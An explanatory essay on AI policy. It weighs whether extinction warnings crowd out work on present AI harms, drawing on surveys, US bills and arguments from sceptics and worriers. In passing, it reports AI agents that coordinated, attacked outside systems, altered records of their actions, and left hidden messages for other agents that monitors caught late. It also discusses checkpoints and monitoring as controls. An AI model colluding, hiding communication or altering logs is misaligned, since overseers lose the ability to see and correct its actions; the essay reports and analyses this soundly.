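| Rating | February: 3,000 Americans | May: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June: 4,800 Americans |
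|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about present harms. In February, the headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms.

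The drop of 0.42 in May is the only real sign of crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that experiment, so one or two would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of the usual significance threshold. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop among Americans was probably small. But only the May experiment included Britons, so the headlines could have had a different effect in Britain.

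These experiments are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. They were also volunteers from a survey website, and probably few were editors or legislators. Another weakness is that rating scales let people give high marks to everything. Someone who rates both kinds of risk at 9 out of 10 may still have time to write to a senator about only one.

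*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reaches a similar judgement. It says the experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction warnings simply distract individuals from present harms, but don't settle how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

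### What the public fears most

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, even if they had just read about extinction. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than present harms, and that AI was less capable of causing them.

However, participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. This is odd because human extinction would be far worse than biased software by almost any standard. Some participants may have found extinction too hard to imagine, or may have rated each outcome without comparing it to the others.

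The Blue Rose poll of September 2026 points the same way, since more people expected extensive job losses than thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival. But the questions covered different periods, and they measured what people expect rather than what they want governments to deal with first. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely may still want governments to make preventing it their top priority.

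Other recent evidence is less specific. In an October Reuters poll, most American voters said that Congress and the Trump administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The following month, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one case (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Those votes show that people will act on a local, present harm from AI, but none of the measures concerned extinction.

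### Coverage, money and researchers

The first surge of extinction warnings, in the spring of 2023, is a rough test of whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose afterwards. Searches for prominent critics of present harms, including Whittaker and Buolamwini, stayed about level or rose. Whittaker and two other critics, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around that time.

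After adjustment for growing interest in AI generally, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear change. These estimates are weak because the adjustment cannot remove the effect of every other event, such as a copyright lawsuit that made headlines in a week with little news about extinction.

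Search data also measure readers' curiosity rather than what editors choose to publish. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their point that alarmist coverage of AI often draws on extinction themes. This makes it plausible that extinction warnings displace coverage of present harms, but showing that they do would require knowing what the newspapers would have printed instead.

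Funding for work on present harms continued, at least initially. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to organisations in this field, including Buolamwini's group and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Some of the grants came well after the surge. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to such work, but set no timetable.

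Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of these grants before the surge. The grants are good evidence that funding didn't suddenly collapse, but almost no evidence about a slow decline or the effect of the much louder warnings of 2026.

Extinction warnings almost certainly draw some researchers away from present harms. A doctoral student who writes a thesis on loss of control can't also write it on biased hiring software. But the total amount of work on present harms falls only if enough of these students would otherwise have chosen it, and some would have studied mathematics or worked for a bank. Likewise, a foundation that funds AI safety because it fears extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case its decision took no money from work on AI fraud.

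### When both kinds of attention rise

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could have increased attention to both extinction risk and present harms, so the figures for 2023 don't show that extinction warnings helped the people working on present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, uses this point against the critics. One version of their argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. The analysis offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. It also questions whether hype would necessarily distract anyone, because companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that executives who oppose binding rules and promote self-regulation could distract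 from present harms, but that would be an effect of lobbying, which they can do without mentioning extinction.

ChatGPT's influence makes it just as hard to show that extinction warnings didn't crowd out coverage of present harms. Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have tripled the coverage of biased software, but the warnings held the increase to a doubling. The critics would be right that the warnings reduced this coverage, even though it rose steeply.

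Hoes and Gilardi could identify a cause because they chose at random who read what, but they studied members of the public rather than institutions. The figures on grants concern institutions, but nobody chose at random which foundations received the warnings, so the figures can't establish whether the warnings affected grants. A better test would compare technology reporters who covered the extinction statement of May 2023 with similar reporters who were on holiday that week. If those who covered it went on to write fewer stories on fraud and bias, the warnings probably displaced some coverage.

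### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives seemed to confirm the critics' fears about lawmakers. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have created federal rules for catastrophic risks from AI. For three years, it would also have preempted state laws on AI model development, meaning that federal law would have overridden them.

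The draft defined catastrophe much more broadly than extinction. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it meant a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, so a large cyberattack could qualify. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing such risks, and could have been fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

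The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft did nothing about discrimination, consumer fraud or harm to young people's mental health, Insurance Journal reported. But the draft covered more than catastrophes. It would also have made companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted laws that apply to everyone, remedies under common law (law made by judges' decisions), and laws about what happens once a model is in use. Adam Raine's parents could therefore have continued their product liability claims against OpenAI, and the states could have continued to sue it for deceiving consumers.

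The table combines the sponsors' account, from *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), with a less favourable one from *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Charlie Bullock is a legal researcher who works mainly on catastrophic risks.

| State law or claim | Probable effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| Product liability and negligence claims | Kept |
| General laws on consumer privacy, civil rights, employment and child sexual abuse material | Kept |
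| Safety laws for the most advanced models in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by federal rules |
| California's duty to publish summaries of training data | Suspended |
| California's duty to watermark AI-generated media | Partly suspended |
| Texas's ban on developing AI in order to make illegal deepfakes | Suspended, in Bullock's view |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Suspended, in Bullock's view |
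| Idaho's and other states' safety rules for children's chatbots | Disputed |

The dispute over chatbots depends on whether a company can make one safe without changing the underlying model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that only different training can stop a model from encouraging self-harm or making fake nudes. It concludes that state laws against either would count as rules on development.

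That goes too far. In January, X got Grok's account to ignore most requests for bikini pictures, while the separate Grok app still made sexual content. This suggests that a company can restrict a finished product without retraining the model. But a filter may be a poor substitute for training when the danger builds up over months of conversation, as it allegedly did for Raine.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. A ban on selling chatbots unless developers had trained them in a certain way could fail for the same reason.

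*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objects that he overlooks the word "model". The draft covered the development of AI models, which is much narrower than the development of every app that uses one. This is a good answer for many laws. If a state required a companion app to remind teenagers every hour that they were talking to a machine, a programmer could add a timer without changing the model. The answer is weaker for a law requiring the chatbot never to claim to be human, because the company might have to retrain the model to comply.

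Bullock worries more about laws that states had not yet passed. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the draft would have stopped them from regulating AI development until about 2029.

### Why the sponsors wanted preemption

The draft is good evidence that a bill about catastrophes can weaken protections against present harms, but much weaker evidence that extinction warnings were the reason. In 2025 Republicans had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and according to Bullock they offered essentially nothing to replace those laws. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Obernolte, who had supported the ban, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill with preemption.

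The arguments for preemption were mostly about business and foreign policy. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House said states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects national security. Trahan recalls the administration arguing that any safeguards would surrender America's lead to China. She said she backed the draft because of Claude Mythos's hacking ability, which is a present-day risk.

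A weaker version of the critics' claim is still plausible. Trahan accepted preemption in return for the rules on catastrophes, so concern about catastrophes may have made it easier for a Democrat to give up other protections. Bullock himself thought it made no political sense to trade away child-safety laws for a bill with no child-safety provisions.

But people who worry about catastrophes were among the bargain's loudest opponents. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but told Roll Call that this did not justify preempting state laws, partly because those laws did far more for child safety and consumers. His group also had its own reason to object, since the draft would have replaced state safety laws for advanced models. Still, campaigners whose fear of extinction made them indifferent to present harms would probably not have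 raised child safety.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would override state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In seven weeks, the sponsors had largely separated the catastrophe rules from the threat to consumer laws, so regulating catastrophic risk did not require weakening those laws.

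### What other lawmakers did

Elsewhere in American politics, lawmakers have often been quicker to act on present harms than on catastrophic ones. Congress passed the Take It Down Act against fake nudes in 2025. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). On 1 December Trahan was still urging Congress to pass a law on catastrophic AI risk.

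MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes nearly the reverse of crowding out. After pressure from Washington, Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or amended bills on the most advanced models, while measures to protect children went ahead. This happened because a federal executive order exempted child-safety laws, so legislators found it easier to regulate chatbots for teenagers.

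Abroad, the critics' best evidence is the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction. The British organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But Britain later criminalised nudification tools, so the summit did not stop its lawmakers from acting on a present harm.

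The EU did postpone protections against biased software, but none of its official reasons had anything to do with extinction.

### Plans after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Their plans cover both present and future risks. Reuters reports that they intend to introduce bills to protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centres, to require independent testing of advanced AI, and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named electricity costs as one of his priorities.

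Trahan is working on several of these at once. She is updating the FRONTIER Act to place evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require those companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a company to fix or pause a dangerous model. One of her reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. She also published a draft on liability in October and plans a bill on companies' responsibility for harmful AI systems. In her December article, she wrote that Americans expect lawmakers "to do more than merely prevent an AI-induced disaster".

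These plans show that one party, and even one legislator, can pursue both kinds of protection, but not that concern about catastrophes made Democrats more eager to help consumers. Rising electricity bills, the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and the break-ins by AI agents could explain the agenda on their own.

Announcing a bill is also much easier than passing one. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to bills Congress must pass every year, as the policy analyst Ed Mills suggested to Reuters. They would then probably have to bargain over which provisions to keep. If they gave up liability or consumer protections to save the rules on catastrophes, critics would have a much better example of present harms being crowded out than the June draft.

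## The argument for putting present harms first, premise by premise

Present harms could deserve priority even if extinction warnings took no attention away from them. The full argument for putting them first runs as follows:

1. AI already does real and serious harm.
2. Scenarios in which AI causes human extinction are speculative.
3. Attention, money and staff time are scarce.
4. Policy works better when people can observe a harm and test remedies for it.
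5. Present harms should therefore come first.

Few of the argument's defenders rely equally on all four premises. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, relies mainly on the contrast between actual and speculative risks. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They accept that extinction is possible and that some research on it is worthwhile, but they don't think preventing it should be a global priority.

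The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor care most about which policies work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool that people can control without drastic government intervention. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball wants urgent laws against present dangers and finds the evidence for extinction risk weak.

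In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, the Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick said that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse. He complains that a thousand other problems get too little attention, so his argument needs only the premises about real harms and scarce attention.

### Harms that have happened and harms that people expect

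Almost nobody disputes that AI does serious harm now, but lists of present harms often include some that have not happened yet. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides AI risks into observable and speculative ones. It counts lost jobs as observable because more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", but that is a forecast. Mollick's main example is also AI's effect on jobs, which he includes among things "that are already going to happen". Narayanan and Kapoor expect that effect to come slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise first.

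Ball lists deepfakes that undermine democracy alongside fraud and AI-made child abuse images, but the threat from these deepfakes is also disputed. In a 2024 essay listed in their *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

Anyone who puts present harms first because people have observed them can't use that reason for mass unemployment, which is still a prediction, though a far less exotic one than extinction. The reason works much better for fraud, nudification and computer break-ins.

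### What "speculative" means

Calling an event speculative can mean that nobody has observed it or that it probably won't happen. Nobody has observed extinction caused by AI, so it is speculative in the first sense, but that doesn't make it unlikely.

Richards and colleagues need the second sense, because they call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object instead that the published probabilities are guesses presented as measurements. Ball similarly objects that nobody asked Evan Hubinger how he had arrived at a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. These are good reasons to distrust Hubinger's number, but if nobody can estimate the probability reliably, Richards and colleagues can't know that it is extremely low.

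Past data don't help much in estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. But that trend line would describe today's systems, and the worry is about much more capable ones.

A more useful test is whether the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe are appearing. Several sceptics named such steps and said they were absent, a claim readers can check.

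| What sceptics said was missing | What has appeared since | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents close to doing AI research as well as a technician | Agents that make progress on research tasks with checkable answers | Reliable judgement on open-ended research |
| Sustained self-improvement | AI that helps its developers build its successors | A cycle of improvement that no longer needs people |
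| AI that acts strategically on its own | Agents that planned together, attacked outsiders and altered some records of what they did | Evidence that they wanted more than to pass a test |
| Lethal misalignment that nobody can fix | Misaligned agents that broke into real systems | Deaths from such attacks, or proof that the problem is unfixable |
| An automated economy that could sustain AI without people | Nothing close | Automated mines, chip factories and power stations |

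The first row comes from Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025), which said there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research at even a technician's level. That claim was out of date by August 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not AI enthusiasts, wrote that agents could make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, and that companies were using them productively to make AI systems more efficient.

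The next three rows come from El Louadi, who wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed any of these things. He argued, among other things, that progress was getting more expensive, since yearly gains on MMLU, a popular test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whether or not their other abilities keep improving.

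Self-improvement matters most to forecasts of a sudden loss of control, and some recent evidence supports the sceptics. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

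Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have released stronger models since July, when *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the paper behind the essay, appeared. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that open-ended research was a bottleneck last summer, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will last.

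Bottlenecks can greatly limit how much AI agents speed up research. If agents do 80% of the work in a 100-day project a hundred times faster, and the remaining 20% takes as long as before, the project takes 20.8 days. That is only about five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It is a good argument against an overnight explosion in progress, but a fivefold speed-up would still leave governments much less time to react than they are used to.

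Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate the danger from people misusing AI. *AI is not normal technology* names biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk and argues that some of the pair's predictions about AI's skill at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. It largely accepts their view of the labour market in 2035. Some specialists have also become more worried about losing control of AI. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

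### Whether people would have time to intervene

The sceptics' strongest argument concerns the last row of the table. Richards and colleagues note that species usually drive others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI does none of these by itself. People supply its electricity and chips, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply, unless people had first automated everything from mining to laying cables. Richards and colleagues call each step towards such an economy a checkpoint, at which people would notice the danger and could stop.

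*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* objects that checkpoints are much less dependable once a superintelligence exists, because it could manipulate people into giving it what it needs. By this reasoning, the best time to intervene is before anyone builds one. Richards and colleagues respond to the worry about manipulation by recommending work on present-day scams and false information. That would help, but learning to spot phishing emails would only modestly prepare people for an adversary that can out-argue them.

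A checkpoint also works only if somebody is watching it. OpenAI's monitoring sent an alert 11 days after one of its agents found a way to leave messages for the others. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says people could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Her point is not very reassuring, because the checkpoint argument assumes that people will pay attention.

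When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the same attack. Ball responded, in effect, that this was a weak answer. Ball has a point, since nobody has seen the later steps that would lead from a break-in to everyone's death.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics often also question the motives behind extinction warnings. Nature argued that talk of an all-powerful AI makes countries compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws public attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Benthall (2026), in *the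 potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the latest warnings came just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

The history of other industries suggests otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments* notes that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Frightening the public is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the warnings as another reason not to trust private companies with the technology.

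Sceptics can have interests of their own. A vice president at Google co-wrote the Noema essay, and Meta gives Brookings unrestricted funding. On the other side, an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, co-wrote *Examining Popular Arguments*. These connections don't show that anyone's argument is wrong.

A speaker's motives matter less when the claim can be tested, but nobody can test whether AI will cause extinction. Much of the evidence is the opinion of people who work on AI, so it is reasonable to ask what they gain from being believed, and to discount an unsupported estimate from someone with shares to sell. A motive to exaggerate, however, is not evidence that the danger is small. Ignoring everything that company employees say would still leave the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio, a university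 professor.

A related argument is that the people giving the warnings don't act on them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the Statement on AI Risk, said that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. An executive could answer that rivals would carry on, which is a convenient answer but may be true. Either way, a company's failure to stop is better evidence of its priorities than of how dangerous AI is.

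Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. But in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, he argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and decide who counts as an expert. He also dislikes reports that a model has "gone rogue", because they shift the blame from the company to the machine. One can accept all of this and still fear extinction, since a company can be entirely to blame for a system it cannot control.

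### Scarce attention and the "false choice"

Governments pass only so many laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems, so work on one risk can leave less time for others. Richards and colleagues write that prioritising existential risk may make known harms harder to reduce, but that "the converse is not true".

That claim is hard to reconcile with limited resources. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors. If it sends 18 to check hiring software for bias, only two are left to check whether developers are monitoring their agents, and the same shortage arises in reverse. The claim could be right only if work on present harms also protected people from extinction, while work on extinction did nothing for present victims. But Richards and colleagues themselves say that research on detecting manipulative AI, which some people do because they fear extinction, would have immediate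 benefits.

The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, deny that lawmakers have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. They argue that both kinds of risk call for oversight at every stage, from a model's design to changes after its release. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new threats instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe can also win over people who would not normally support a law about privacy or discrimination.

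The main example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same tests can reveal toxic replies, dangerous knowledge and how easily someone can manipulate the model. The table compares red teaming with other measures.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming before release | Finds harmful replies and help with crime | Can reveal dangerous abilities and loss of control |
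| Liability for developers | Compensates victims and rewards care | Weak, because nobody can sue after an extinction |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Makes biological attacks harder, with or without AI | Obstructs one possible route to a catastrophe |
| Removing bias from training data | Makes some decisions fairer | Probably none |
| Limits on the speed of AI progress | Little for people already harmed | Gives researchers more time to find safeguards |

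The overlap is largest when the catastrophe would come through something other than AI. Benthall uses a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. In many extinction scenarios the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If such a virus is possible, somebody may eventually make it without AI, so Benthall would invest in public health and make anyone who creates one liable. These measures do less against an AI that seeks power for itself. For that case, Benthall suggests studying how people have resisted domination in the past and how they could cut off an AI's energy and components.

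Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw another link between present harms and extinction in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). An existential risk factor, such as a war between great powers, makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. They suggest that AI already contributes to such factors, for example by encouraging an arms race in which countries neglect safety. Brauner and Chan likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, 2023) that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

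These connections give someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about some present harms, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer theirs as a hypothesis and don't measure how strong it is. The connections also don't cover every victim. A fake nude of a schoolgirl can ruin her year, and preventing it would barely change the chance of extinction. She deserves help anyway, so it would be unwise to base the case for helping her on a connection to extinction.

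### Where the aims conflict

Addressing present harms and preventing extinction conflict most clearly over open-weight models. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on releasing models make sense for someone trying to prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control. But the same limits could make AI systems less transparent and protect the largest companies from competition.

Kapoor and Narayanan add a practical objection in their May 2026 update for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an effective ban would have to be very intrusive, with licences for new models and government control over what researchers publish. They concede that a few months' delay could still help defenders prepare.

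People with present-day concerns are on both sides of this dispute. A small business may depend on a model it can download for free, while a woman whose neighbour uses such a model to make fake nude images from her photographs would be better off if nobody could download it. A legislator who puts present harms first still has to decide which of them to favour.

The conflict over staff time is simpler. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers free next month. They could improve how its chatbot answers suicidal teenagers or build a monitor for agents that escape from tests, but they can't spend the same hours on both. Tokson and colleagues are persuasive about laws, because a legislature can put two duties into one bill. But more engineers are harder to get, because even if a government pays to train them or makes companies hire them, that takes years.

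Richards and colleagues also worry that if researchers had to complete paperwork on how their work might contribute to extinction, they would spend less time checking it for bias and reproducibility. *Examining Popular Arguments* accepts that there may be some trade-offs too. Removing bias from a training set, for instance, could be a high priority for one group and useless to another.

### Learning from harms that people can observe

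When a harm has already happened, a government can try a remedy and see whether the harm declines. Regulators could count Grok's sexualised pictures before and after X restricted them. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions based on predictions need a stronger justification because predicted harms can't be checked this way.

Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computing. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because it feared criminals would use encryption to hide. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedy was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, not limits on who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan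 call this approach resilience and want to extend it to schools, hospitals and power grids.

They admit that the worms caused chaos before defences improved. A society can learn from this kind of damage as long as it survives. *Examining Popular Arguments* notes that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2024 that concrete evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late.

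An observable harm can still be hard to reduce. In El Louadi's own classification, the concentration of power in a few AI companies is observable but hard to do anything about. Kapoor and Narayanan say the federal government had done little by May 2026 about audits and transparency, which people on both sides support. They blame a political system in which one dramatic order is easier than years of coordinated work. If they are right, governments may fail to carry out resilience even though it is the better policy.

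*Radical Optionality* proposes preparing for several futures at once. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what the risks will be, and that governments will have to oversee the technology in some way. It concludes that governments should build the capacity for that oversight now. Hiring people who understand AI would be a fairly cheap precaution because they would be useful whether the next emergency is a wave of fraud or an escaped AI agent.

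Since the break-ins of 2026, researchers have also been able to test some remedies for misbehaving agents. Anthropic, for example, replayed an incident and gave the model a permitted way to quit. That remedy may not work on a more capable system, especially one that recognises a test. Researchers will keep getting such evidence only if companies report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe if regulators interpret the law too narrowly.

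### Eighty-two thousand lives

People who think extinction is unlikely may still want to make it a priority, because it would kill so many. There are about 8.2 billion people in the world. If a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the expected number of lives it saves is

8,200,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 82,000.

If we count only people alive today, and not those who would have been born later, a programme certain to save 1,000 people from present harms would do as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by only 1 in 8.2 million.

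Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a harm is infinite, it outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, and the calculation becomes useless. This is a fair objection to some versions of the reasoning, but here the loss is 8.2 billion lives, which is finite.

The more serious problem is that nobody can show that a policy achieves the reduction. Suppose that a law cuts the risk from 2% to 1.999%. The world would look the same as if the law had done nothing. The law could even have raised the risk, for example by slowing down careful developers while reckless ones caught up. If it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the expected benefit falls from 82,000 lives to 16,400. If the chances are the other way round,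 the law can be expected to cause 16,400 deaths. The calculation multiplies a very large number by a guess, so a small change in the guess can reverse the answer.

The total risk also limits how many lives a policy can save. If Hubinger is right about 10%, a policy has to remove only one ten-thousandth of the danger to save 82,000 lives in expectation. If the true risk is one in a million, removing all of it would save 8,200. So the calculation still depends on the disputed likelihood of extinction.

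Governments act without proof in other areas. Nobody can prove that the hotline between Washington and Moscow prevented a nuclear war, yet few people would disconnect it. It is also cheap and unlikely to increase the risk of war. The expected-value argument works well for measures like that, but it is a much weaker reason for policies that would impose large costs or might backfire.

### Frozen O-rings

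The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His defense of paying attention to unlikely catastrophes therefore doesn't rely on an exact number of lives.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, called O-rings, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, and the night before the launch they argued for a delay. NASA officials dismissed their concerns, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

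Price thinks that Nature made a similar mistake when it dismissed warnings from leading AI scientists as fearmongering. He argues that the editors needed great certainty to set such a risk aside, and he doubts that they had the expertise to be that certain. As a crude upper limit for an acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. One objection to his rule is that anyone could use it to block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on experts to exclude the absurd cases, and that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny.

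The comparison with Challenger gives only limited support to warnings about extinction. The engineers had designed the rocket, and they could name the part that would fail and the temperature that would cause the failure. Nobody warning about extinction can be so specific, and Price grants that expertise is less clear-cut in the case of AI. Waiting for a warmer day to launch would also have done very little harm compared with a long delay to AI, which could postpone medical treatments as well as dangers.

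Price's rule is a convincing reason to keep investigating extinction risk, but it is much less help in deciding how to divide a budget. Richards and colleagues point out that societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because other problems are more pressing. Governments still track asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether the impact would change the asteroid's path. Price and Richards could both approve of that amount of effort.

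### What it means to come first

None of the writers discussed here seems to want work on extinction to wait until present harms are under control, which is one way to read putting those harms "first". If it had to wait, it would never start, because there will always be fraud. Brookings recommends spending "the bulk" of time and energy on urgent risks, and says that the danger from highly capable systems must eventually be faced. Mollick objects only to extinction taking all the attention.

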